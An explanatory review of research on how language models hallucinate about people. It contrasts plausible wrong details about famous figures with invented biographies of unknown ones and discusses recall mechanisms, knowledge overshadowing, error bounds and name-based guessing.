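# Plausible Errors about Famous People and Invented Biographies of Unknown Ones in Language Models

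## What is the difference between a wrong detail and an invented life?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to ask about politicians, authors, colleagues and neighbours. Some of the answers contain fluent statements that are false or have no basis. Researchers call these hallucinations, though some prefer the word "confabulation". Hallucinations about people take two main forms. A model can give a well-known person a false but plausible detail, or it can make up most of a life for someone it has no information about.

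*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two made-up examples of model output. A model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his political career began in Chicago and a great many documents mention him and the city together, so the error depends on his name. Portland has no such tie to Brenda Johnston. The model could have given the same answer for almost any other unknown name, because the sentence calls for a city and Portland is a familiar American one.

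### How a model comes to have an answer

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts over an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next word well. If many documents give Honolulu as Obama's birthplace, training adjusts the parameters so that his name, together with words about birth, makes "Honolulu" likely. The model stores the fact only in this sense, and has no separate file on Obama. In this example, Obama is the subject, meaning the person or thing asked about, and birthplace is the attribute, meaning the property we want to know.

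Following earlier work by Mor Geva and others, Cheang and colleagues describe recall in three steps. The early layers of the network build a representation of the subject, filled with information that the training text associated with that name. The middle layers carry this information to the end of the sentence through a mechanism called attention. The upper layers select the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

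A model that gives a wrong answer about someone with a Wikipedia article may still have the right one stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and having it supply the fact, and they tested recall with plain questions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. The standard was strict, since a model had to get four versions of a question right most of the time, but the gap is still large.

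What makes outright invention possible is the last step of the computation. The model assigns every word w in its vocabulary a score s(w), and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary.

Whatever the scores, the probabilities are positive and add up to one, so there is always a next word, even when the parameters hold nothing about the subject. Suppose "Portland" gets 3 percent after Brenda Johnston's name and every other word gets less. A program that picks the most likely word will print "Portland", which will look as definite on the screen as "Honolulu" does for Obama.

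Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that the same thing happens with right answers. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it stores the writer's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. It may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows those words. They examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used to study recall in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and judged that 510 probably relied on such surface cues.

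Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by declining to answer or writing that it does not know. A base language model writes "I don't know" only if that continuation is more likely than a guess such as "Portland." Developers train chatbots to abstain more often, with uneven results. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

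### Fitting errors and wholesale inventions

A fitting error, also called profile-consistent confabulation, is a false attribute that agrees with the subject's public profile. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won that prize, but the claim describes Murakami's novels accurately, and a novelist of his standing might win a Nobel.

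A wholesale invention is a description in which the model makes up most or all of the attributes because it knows little or nothing about the subject. The answer "Portland" is a single guess, but a model that is asked for Brenda Johnston's biography and does not abstain has to make many guesses, about her schooling, work, family and honours.

A fitting error is a single false claim, while a wholesale invention is a whole answer. Some mistakes are neither, such as "Italo Calvino was a football player", a sentence used in *PFME* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It gets one detail wrong about a famous novelist, but the detail doesn't fit anything known about him.

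### Where published taxonomies draw the line

Researchers have proposed many ways to sort hallucinations by the form of the error, its cause, or how it seems to a reader, but none that sorts them by fit.

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) classify errors by form, and in particular by what it would take to correct the sentence. In an entity error, one wrong name, date or place makes an otherwise true sentence false. If a model gives Lionel Messi's birthday as June 12, changing the date to June 24 corrects the sentence. In an invented error, the model describes something that does not exist. Their examples are a book called *The Messi Diaries* and a "famous airplane kick". Annotators who marked up answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models classified 48.3 percent of the errors they found as entity errors and 14.1 percent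 as invented errors.

Those figures are a poor guide to how many errors fit, because an error can be easy to repair without fitting the person, or hard to repair and still fit. *The Messi Diaries* is an invention by form, but a memoir suits a star footballer. *Iron Hammer and Water*, a nonexistent novel that Deng and colleagues attribute to Calvino in their revision of the scheme, likewise suits a novelist. Their footballing Calvino doesn't fit, but it is an entity error, just like Messi's wrong birthday. Chicago and Portland also belong to the same class, since each is one wrong city, provided that somebody can establish where Brenda Johnston was really born. The classes are also hard to apply. The annotators for Mishra and colleagues agreed on whether a sentence contained an error 75.1 percent of the time, but on its exact type only 60.3 percent. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*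 (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used the same six types in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and agreement also dropped when annotators had to name the type.

Sorting false answers by cause separates Obama from Johnston more clearly. Cheang and colleagues call a false answer an associated hallucination if it depends on what the model has learned to associate with the subject, and an unassociated hallucination if it depends little on the subject's name. They test this by blocking the model's access to the name and measuring how much its predictions change. In their example, Chicago is an associated answer for Obama, and Portland is an unassociated one for Johnston. This is the closest match to the distinction between errors that fit the person and wholesale inventions, but it only approximates it, because they tested one-line completions rather than biographies and because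 a name can strongly influence an answer that doesn't fit the person.

Another test of cause, used in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), is whether the model errs despite having the correct answer stored in its parameters. This is separate from whether the error comes from an association. For example, *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes models that name a film's producer when asked for its director. The producer is associated with the film whether or not the model has also stored the director's name.

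Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors by rewording the question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. This definition is much narrower than everyday usage. If a model said Obama was born in Chicago but answered Honolulu to "What is Obama's birthplace?", Chicago would not count as a confabulation. About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels, though trying more can always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion and never the reverse.

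In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) trace models' errors to the training text by checking whether it contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. When models named the wrong colleges for US senators, the training text often contained the right ones. It can also contain both correct and incorrect versions of a fact. For example, a large text collection may include news articles that say Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. A model that gave his birthplace as Kenya could be repeating those websites, while the answer "Chicago" would need a different explanation.

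*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) classifies errors by how they appear to a reader. GPT-3.5 was asked to write "minor" hallucinations, with subtle fabrications that a reader would not instantly identify, and "major" ones, with noticeable fabrications. Where the true answer included the word "white", the minor version had a pale violet hue, and the major version had neon green and a secret kept by the world's space agencies. The questions were about general knowledge, not people. The minor and major categories do not correspond to fitting errors and invented lives, because a biography of somebody like Brenda Johnston as a nurse from Portland can be made up and still contain nothing that a reader who has never heard of her would notice.

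A finding about entity errors, then, cannot stand in for a finding about associated hallucinations, and neither of them measures what readers overlook.

### The fame of the person and the fame of the fact

Popularity here means how well known a subject is. Researchers usually measure it indirectly. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how much the web discusses someone, while other studies count mentions in text. These measures agree only loosely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of 0.335 between page views and frequency in Wikipedia text, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A person can get a burst of public attention even if little is written about them.

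More important, a model learns particular facts, and a person's popularity doesn't show how common each fact about them is in the training text. Kalai and colleagues contrast Einstein's birthday, which appears repeatedly in training text, with birthdays that appear only once, for example in an obituary. Ni and colleagues separately counted how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject, how many cover the correct answer, and how many Wikipedia documents mention both. Of the three counts, the last had the strongest correlation with whether a model answered correctly when the other two were held constant.

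Their figures for basketball players illustrate this. The median player whose birthplace ChatGPT (an older version, GPT-3.5) got right had entries in 9 language editions, compared with 7 for those it got wrong, so the two groups differed little in fame. But the median number of documents that mention both player and birthplace was 3 for the right answers and 1 for the wrong ones. The birthplaces were also better known among the right answers, so the joint count is not the whole explanation.

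Crossing the two kinds of fame gives four situations.

| | Often-repeated fact | Seldom-repeated fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-known subject** | Albert Einstein's birthday: models seldom get it wrong | A US senator's college: models may name a wrong one, although the right one is in the training text |
| **Little-known subject** | The famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis): the answer may depend on which way round the question runs | Adam Kalai's birthday: three attempts, three wrong dates |

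A little-known subject can have one well-recorded fact, as the Boardwalk club does in text about Oasis. Calderon and colleagues note that a model may be able to say where Oasis first played but still fail when the question starts from the club. Across their facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of those it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 percent when the order was reversed. Questions about obscure people are often reversed in this sense, because the obscure person appears in the text as a detail in a famous person's story.

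Fame does help on average. In the same test, Gemini-3-Pro stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed. But a statement about a celebrity is not always more likely to be correct. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recovered more of the recorded facts about popular subjects than about obscure ones, but only 62 percent of its statements about popular subjects were correct, compared with 69 percent for obscure ones. DeepSeek V3.2 was more accurate on popular subjects, so the drop may be specific to certain models.

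Some errors fall between a wrong detail and an invented life. One is the namesake mix-up, in which a model gives Brenda Johnston the real career of a different Brenda Johnston, so the biography is false even though every detail is true of someone. Another is a true outline with one invented event. Ravichander and colleagues asked models about "the famous meeting" between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 never answered as if such a meeting had happened, while the small model RedPajama 3B did so in 63 percent of cases. A model may have both famous men's biographies right and still invent the meeting.

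The errors about Adam Kalai's dissertation also fall between a wrong detail and an invented life. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for its title, they got three plausible titles about algorithms and machine learning, with dates from 2002 to 2007. None had the right title or the right year, 2001. These titles suit a computer scientist's work, whereas the birthday guesses had no visible connection to Kalai. A model can evidently have enough information about a person to invent details that fit their field, but too little to get those details right.

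### What "hard to catch" can mean

The common claim that plausible errors are harder to catch conflates three kinds of difficulty, and an error can be hard to catch in one way but easy in another.

An error is hard to suspect if nothing prompts a reader to check it, which is why Kim and colleagues regard confident errors as the dangerous ones. Chicago is also hard to suspect because it matches what people remember about Obama, while most readers remember nothing about Brenda Johnston that could contradict Portland. Plausibility varies a good deal even among errors planted deliberately. In a study by ul Islam and colleagues, annotators read passages in which GPT-4 had planted mistakes. They rated 40.5 percent of the errors they marked as likely or very likely to fool a reader and 46.5 percent as unlikely or very unlikely to.

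An error is hard to detect if the model's signals look the same as they do for a true answer. These signals include the probability of the words in the answer, the activity inside the network, and whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Kalai's three birthdays are detectable because the model gave a different date each time. The wrong answer that Obama comes from Chicago may show no such sign because, as Cheang and colleagues argue, the model produces it by the same process as a correct recollection. A person who knows that Obama comes from Hawaii will reject Chicago at once, but an automatic detector may miss the error.

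An error is hard to refute if no source settles the matter. Any encyclopedia can correct a wrong birthplace for Obama, who was born in Honolulu. Mishra and colleagues observe that a single reference is usually enough to refute an entity error, whereas a fabricated book like *The Messi Diaries* requires thorough checking across several sources to establish that it doesn't exist. For Brenda Johnston, there may be no source to consult, or there may be sources about several women of that name. Liu and colleagues propose a formal definition in which a claim can be true, false or unknown relative to a chosen set of references, and only a false claim makes an answer a hallucination. If the references have no entry for Johnston, "Portland" is unknown, so the model has not hallucinated by that definition.

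## Why does a model give famous people wrong details that fit them?

When a model wrongly says that Obama was born in Chicago, it draws on a true connection between him and the city. Researchers can partly observe how a network looks up facts, and this process helps explain how that connection leads to a wrong answer about his birthplace.

### Following a question through the network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the representation, and a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately and adds information stored in its parameters. The model predicts the next token from the last token's representation.

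In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the three-step account of recall by testing two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 sentences each. In one example, "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music" is the subject and the other words express the relation, which is the link between the subject and the attribute. They blocked attention from the last token to chosen parts of the sentence, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this drop came at earlier layers, so the last token takes in the relation before the subject.

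Researchers also converted the model's representation of a subject back into words. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top-scoring words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from Wikipedia passages about it. When the researchers instead averaged the numbers that the subject's tokens start out with, the share was only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. The early MLPs add most of the additional information.

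These models process text from left to right, so in "Barack Obama was born in the city of" the network fills in its representation of Obama before it reaches the word "born". The representation therefore contains material for many different answers, and the upper layers have to extract the right piece. In about 70 percent of predictions, Geva and colleagues traced the extraction to attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention.

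Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, and many such answers probably come from surface cues rather than recall, as Saynova and colleagues found for GPT-2. Applying the account to errors requires more evidence.

### How Chicago can outscore Honolulu

That extraction is less selective than the three-step account suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each attention head in the model Pythia-2.8B adds to the score of each possible next word, and which part of the sentence the addition comes from. They found that the final score is a sum of separate contributions:

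s(w) = subject heads + relation heads + mixed heads + MLPs

Subject heads read the name and raise the scores of words connected with it. Relation heads read the rest of the sentence and raise the scores of many words of the right type. In "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", they raise the scores of tennis and golf as well as basketball. The MLPs do much the same as the relation heads. Mixed heads read both parts and favour the correct answer more than the others do.

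Subject heads add their contribution whatever the question is. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one still strongly raises the score of "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call a misfire. It is harmless here because basketball isn't a country and gets no support from the rest of the sentence. Chicago, however, is a city closely connected with Obama, so when the question asks for a city, both the subject and the rest of the sentence support it. The following scores are invented and leave out the mixed heads, but they show how the contributions add up.

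| Next word | Added by "Barack Obama" | Added by "was born in the city of" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Chicago | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| senator | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Portland | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Chicago, a wrong answer that fits the famous person, scores 1.0 higher than Honolulu, the right answer, which makes it e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Honolulu comes out on top only if the mixed heads add at least 1.0 more to its score than to Chicago's. The same calculation for Brenda Johnston, the unknown woman in the earlier example, produces a generic guess, Portland, with a score of 2.6, because her name adds almost nothing to any word's score.

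This is an inference from the results of Chughtai and colleagues, who used a small, hand-written set of facts and kept only those where the correct answer was among the model's top ten candidates. They found other attributes of the subject high among the model's candidates, but they didn't measure how often one of these attributes came first.

A mathematical model gives a reason why networks might store people in a way that invites such mistakes. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, considered N subjects with R relations each, where every relation leads to one attribute. They proved that a one-layer network can store each subject as a combination of its attributes, roughly

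e(subject) ≈ v₁ + v₂ + … + v_R

where v₁ encodes the answer to the first relation, v₂ the answer to the second, and so on. A small MLP then acts as a selector that pulls out the part the question asks for. This is economical, because the length of the list of numbers needs to grow only in proportion to R log N. Going from a million subjects to a billion makes it half as long again.

Researchers trained networks on made-up facts, and the networks learned a selector that picks the answer from the subject's representation. When the researchers froze the selector and replaced the subjects' representations with ones for an entirely new set of facts, it still picked the right answers, so the selector holds no facts of its own. If a selector like this picks the wrong attribute, the output should still be an attribute of the right person.

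Ravfogel and colleagues studied a toy network in which all relations share one pool of possible answers, as real questions about places do. Obama, for example, was born in one city, began his career in another and was president in a third, so knowing that the answer is a city isn't enough to pick the right one. Real language models are far more complicated than this network, and the researchers ran only preliminary tests on them.

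### When a common fact drowns out a rare one

In the table, Obama's name contributes more to Chicago than to Honolulu. One reason to expect this is that some facts about a person appear far more often than others. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associates "North Korea" with Kim so strongly that the word "singer" loses its influence. They call this knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its words.

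To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements. In m of the statements, a shared string of tokens plus a distinguishing part a leads to answer A. In n others, fewer in number, the same string plus a different part b leads to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees b and still gives A. Their measure is

R = p(A | shared tokens + b) / p(A | shared tokens + a)

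so R is 0 if the model never makes this mistake, and 1 if swapping a for b makes no difference to how often it answers A. They varied the imbalance P = m/n from 2:1 to 100:1 and found that R followed

R = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to R. The law can hold only over a limited range, since the logarithm grows without end and a probability cannot. R also rose when the distinguishing part made up a smaller share of the sentence. None of the training statements was false, so a model can make this kind of mistake without having read a single document that contains it.

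Only the word "born" separates a question about Obama's birthplace from the many sentences linking him to Chicago. If that word loses its influence, the question becomes a request for a city connected with Obama. But the name can lose its influence too, and the model could then give a little-known person the attributes of a celebrity with the same surname, which might not fit at all. Overshadowing can therefore produce errors that don't fit the person as well as errors that do.

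Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increased with model size. This is compatible with the evidence that larger models store more facts, because a model can store a fact and still favour a more common answer. Calderon and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 to 23 percent, while the share it had stored but could not recall without reasoning rose to a peak of 40 percent.

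The controlled training used random tokens instead of real sentences, so the data was very different from biographies. Zhang and colleagues report that the same law held when they fine-tuned existing models on more natural tasks. They also built a remedy that masks parts of the question to find words with too little influence, then amplifies them. It improved accuracy by 27.9 percent on their own test of overshadowing, which suggests that the information was often available but had too little influence on the answer.

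### Blocking the name

Cheang and colleagues, in work first posted in October 2025, started from wrong answers about real people, which none of these other experiments did. They took facts about people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and turned them into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They then had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete the sentences, always using the most likely next token.

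They then ran each sentence again while blocking attention to the person's name, and compared the probabilities for the next token before and after. To measure the shift they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) is the probability of token w with the name available and Q(w) its probability with the name blocked, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w)), where M(w) = (P(w) + Q(w))/2.

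The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking the name reverses their probabilities from 90 and 10 percent to 10 and 90, the divergence is about 0.53. If it reverses them from 60 and 40 percent to 40 and 60, the divergence is about 0.03.

A wrong answer counted as dependent on the name, and so as an associated hallucination, if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. Any other wrong answer counted as an unassociated hallucination.

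| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16 percent of LLaMA's errors and 14 percent of Mistral's. They occurred mostly with well-known people.

Cheang and colleagues then traced how information moved through the network for each group. They corrupted the representation of the name at different layers, blocked attention from the name to the last token, and corrupted the representation of the last token. Interference disrupted correct answers and associated errors in the same places, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

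Other measurements supported the same conclusion. In LLaMA, the representations of the names were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5 percent smaller for unassociated errors. The researchers also compared last-token representations within each group, using a similarity score that is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. In the early layers, the score was about 0.9 in all groups. By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because information about different people had made the representations less alike. For unassociated errors, it had dropped only to about 0.5, because those representations still mostly reflected the wording of the question.

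Some of this similarity follows from the labelling. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result is expected, because they used attention to sort the errors, but they regard the other two interventions as independent confirmation. One of these, the test on the name, is not very independent. A name can influence a later token only through attention, so an answer that changes when attention is blocked should also change when the name is corrupted.

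In LLaMA, associated errors were barely separable from correct answers. On a standard measure of how well two groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, they scored 0.002 against correct answers, compared with 0.397 for unassociated errors. According to the paper, this overlap is why detectors that rely on a model's internal signals miss many associated errors.

### What the labels leave out

The cut-off is strict because it is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below it, and they would not count as depending on the name either. A wrong answer that draws on the name less than the average correct one counts as unassociated, even if it comes from a real association. The 14 to 16 percent may therefore underestimate the share of errors that draw on what the model learned about the person.

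The count could also be too high, because a name contains clues about a person even when the model knows nothing about them. A model that has never encountered a man called Tomasz Kowalski might guess that his father was Jan Kowalski. Blocking the name would change that guess considerably, so it could count as an associated hallucination. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from shallow patterns, but it can partly guess parents' names the same way.

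An error can depend on the name without seeming plausible to a reader. The experiment tested four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. A wrong date of birth may depend heavily on the name, but nothing a reader knows about the person would make 12 March seem more fitting than 9 May. A wrong spouse would fit if the model named a colleague who often appears in the same articles, but it could also name a stranger. The experiment shows where errors come from but not how convincing they are, because nobody rated the answers for plausibility.

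None of the questions asked for a birthplace, so Obama and Chicago serve only as an illustration. For contrast, Cheang and colleagues present "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct completion. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago, so people evidently also make errors that fit the person.

### Facts that the training text doesn't settle

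A model can also lack the fact, even for a famous person. Kalai and colleagues analyse what they call arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data predicts. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing everything about a politician's career doesn't help anyone work out the day of the year on which the politician was born.

Their argument connects generating statements with judging whether they are valid. Any language model can serve as a test of validity if we accept only the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, no such test can tell the true date from the 364 false ones. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays will still produce dates in the usual format, and most of them will be wrong.

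To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine a birdwatcher who notices that a fifth of all sightings so far were of species seen only once. There are probably many species still to come, and about a fifth of future sightings should be of new ones. In the same way, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong after its initial training. The full bound is

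error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, sr is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, and E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. With 100 million examples, an sr of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least about 18 percent.

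The result uses the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many don't appear at all, so it doesn't mean that a model must forget everything it has read only once. It applies to base models, before developers train them to behave as chatbots. A system that abstains whenever it has no answer can avoid these errors completely.

Hardly anyone has written down some facts about even Obama, such as his great-grandparents' birthdays. Adam Kalai is less famous, though he is a researcher with a substantial public record. DeepSeek-V3 got his birthday wrong three times, guessing 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

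Each of these dates is plausible, since people are born on every day of the year and nothing in Kalai's public profile contradicts any of them. But the answer changed each time, which suggests that the model did not strongly favor any one date. An error like Chicago should be more stable if it comes from one strong association. The data of Cheang and colleagues fit this expectation, since the model concentrated its probability on a few options for associated errors and spread it over many for unassociated ones.

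### Right answers that don't come out

In other cases, the network contains evidence of the right answer but still produces a wrong one. Early evidence of this came from asking for the same fact in different words. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when they asked for his professional field in slightly different words, it replied that the field was unclear from the biographical information provided. They then converted the network's intermediate representations into words. The right answer ranked first at some point in 78 percent of successes and in 31 percent of failures, where another answer later overtook it.

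Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined such cases in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions each. They counted a failure as readable if the first token of the right answer scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type. This comparison rules out the possibility that the network merely contains evidence for "some city". Depending on the method for reading the layers, between 23 and 43 percent of failures were readable. A control version of one method, trained on random labels, flagged only 10 to 15 percent. However, all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures.

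Whether a model produces the right token depends on the gap between that token's final score and its strongest rival's. Ruscio and Thompson split this gap into a part that reflects the model's general preferences and a part specific to the question. In 67 to 82 percent of failures, the general preferences already favoured the wrong token, and they tended to favour common tokens over rare ones. That resembles overshadowing, but removing the component linked to frequency gave the right token the highest score in only 2 to 5 percent of failures, so frequency seems to influence the outcome without usually determining it.

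Raising the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successes worked much better. It put the right token first in 83 to 92 percent of failures, but the model completed the right answer in only 31 to 38 percent. The readable failures were no easier to repair than the others.

Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. Ruscio and Thompson found that some questions produced the right answer in one format but not in another. They copied the network's internal state, partway through the computation, from the successful version into the failing one, and the right token then ranked first in 56 to 89 percent of cases. Copying from a different question did so in at most 12 percent, so the transferred state carried something specific to the fact.

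A separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), tested a simpler intervention, which was to supply the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. The share was between 40 and 50 percent in all but the three weakest models. Supplying a random token made the results worse.

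Completing "Honolulu" correctly from its first few letters doesn't prove that a model had stored the fact, because those letters rule out almost every other city. To account for this, Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same type that had been equally probable. The models continued the right beginnings with more confidence, but they rarely produced them on their own because they gave a higher probability to the wrong start they had already chosen.

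The models could also correct most of the errors that the hint fixed by reasoning before they answered. Calderon and colleagues found a similar effect in much larger systems, where reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 percent of those it had not stored. Even then, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 11 to 12 percent of the facts tested.

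## Where do the details of an invented biography come from?

A model with no information about Brenda Johnston has no facts about her to mix up. Unless it declines to answer, it has to base an invented biography on the kind of answer the question calls for, general patterns in text about people, her name, the wording of the request, and the sentences it has already written.

### Typical answers

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), researchers had BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, complete a sentence about the position Patrick Oboya plays. Its top five words were "centre", "center", "midfielder", "forward" and "midfield". Oboya is a football midfielder, so the third word was right, but "centre" is a position in basketball or rugby. The sentence was enough for BERT to suggest sporting positions, though not always from the right sport.

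A model also learns how common each answer is. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of made-up people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city of residence. The models first learned how often each value occurred in the whole population. If a tenth of the people came from Shanghai, a model at this stage would give Shanghai a 10 percent chance for everybody, which is the best it can do without information about individuals. The models stayed at this level for a while, longer when there were more people to learn about, before they learned who came from where.

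As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data, instead of falling back on these overall frequencies. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had learned about. An invented detail is therefore not always the most common value. Some details may come from a partial match with the name of someone in the training data, but Zucchet and colleagues didn't trace where the particular wrong answers came from.

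The details that a model treats as typical can also be far from typical of real people. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write profiles of people, often giving only a name. The profiles had to include politics, religion, sexual orientation, social class and occupation. GPT-4o mini made 99.8 percent of the people with male names liberal and 93 percent gay or bisexual. The second figure may be so high because writers seldom mention a man's sexual orientation unless he is gay or bisexual, but the experiment didn't test this.

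### Guesses from a name

A person's name is often a clue to their ethnicity. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a review of 13 studies in which name-classification methods correctly identified between 67 and 95 percent of the members of an ethnic group. A model that guesses from a name will therefore often be right, which makes its guesses hard to tell apart from knowledge.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Albanian for Orane Demazis. To measure how much guessing from names helped BERT, the researchers removed questions from a standard test if the answer appeared in the subject's name, as in who makes the Fiat Multipla, or if BERT associated part of a person's name with the answer. BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2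 percent. Most of the fall came from the first filter, but the second removed 56 percent of the questions about nationality.

Invented names provide a cleaner test, because a model can't have learned anything about their owners. Saynova and colleagues used a generator to produce fantasy names as well as German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese ones. GPT-2 XL made "Serok Nuvrome" a citizen of Ukraine and "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada. To find out why, they asked the model where each name was common, and they replaced the name with "He" or "She" to see whether the same country still came up. The answer "Ukraine" depended on the name, while "Canada" depended on the rest of the sentence. Each answer was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, so neither was the result of one particular wording.

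Names also influence invented details that have no necessary connection with them:

- **Sex.** In the profiles that Wang and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2 percent of the people with male names engineers. For female names, the most common occupations were teacher (24.4 percent), engineer (22.2 percent) and executive (21.4 percent).
- **Period.** First names go in and out of fashion, so they hint at a person's age. The same model made 26 percent of the people with names typical of the baby boom generation conservative, compared with 8 percent or fewer in every younger generation.
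- **Religion.** GPT-4o mini made 80 percent of the people with names chosen to suggest a white person Jewish. When the request said "white" and gave no name, it made all of them Christian. The particular names evidently mattered more than the group they were supposed to represent.

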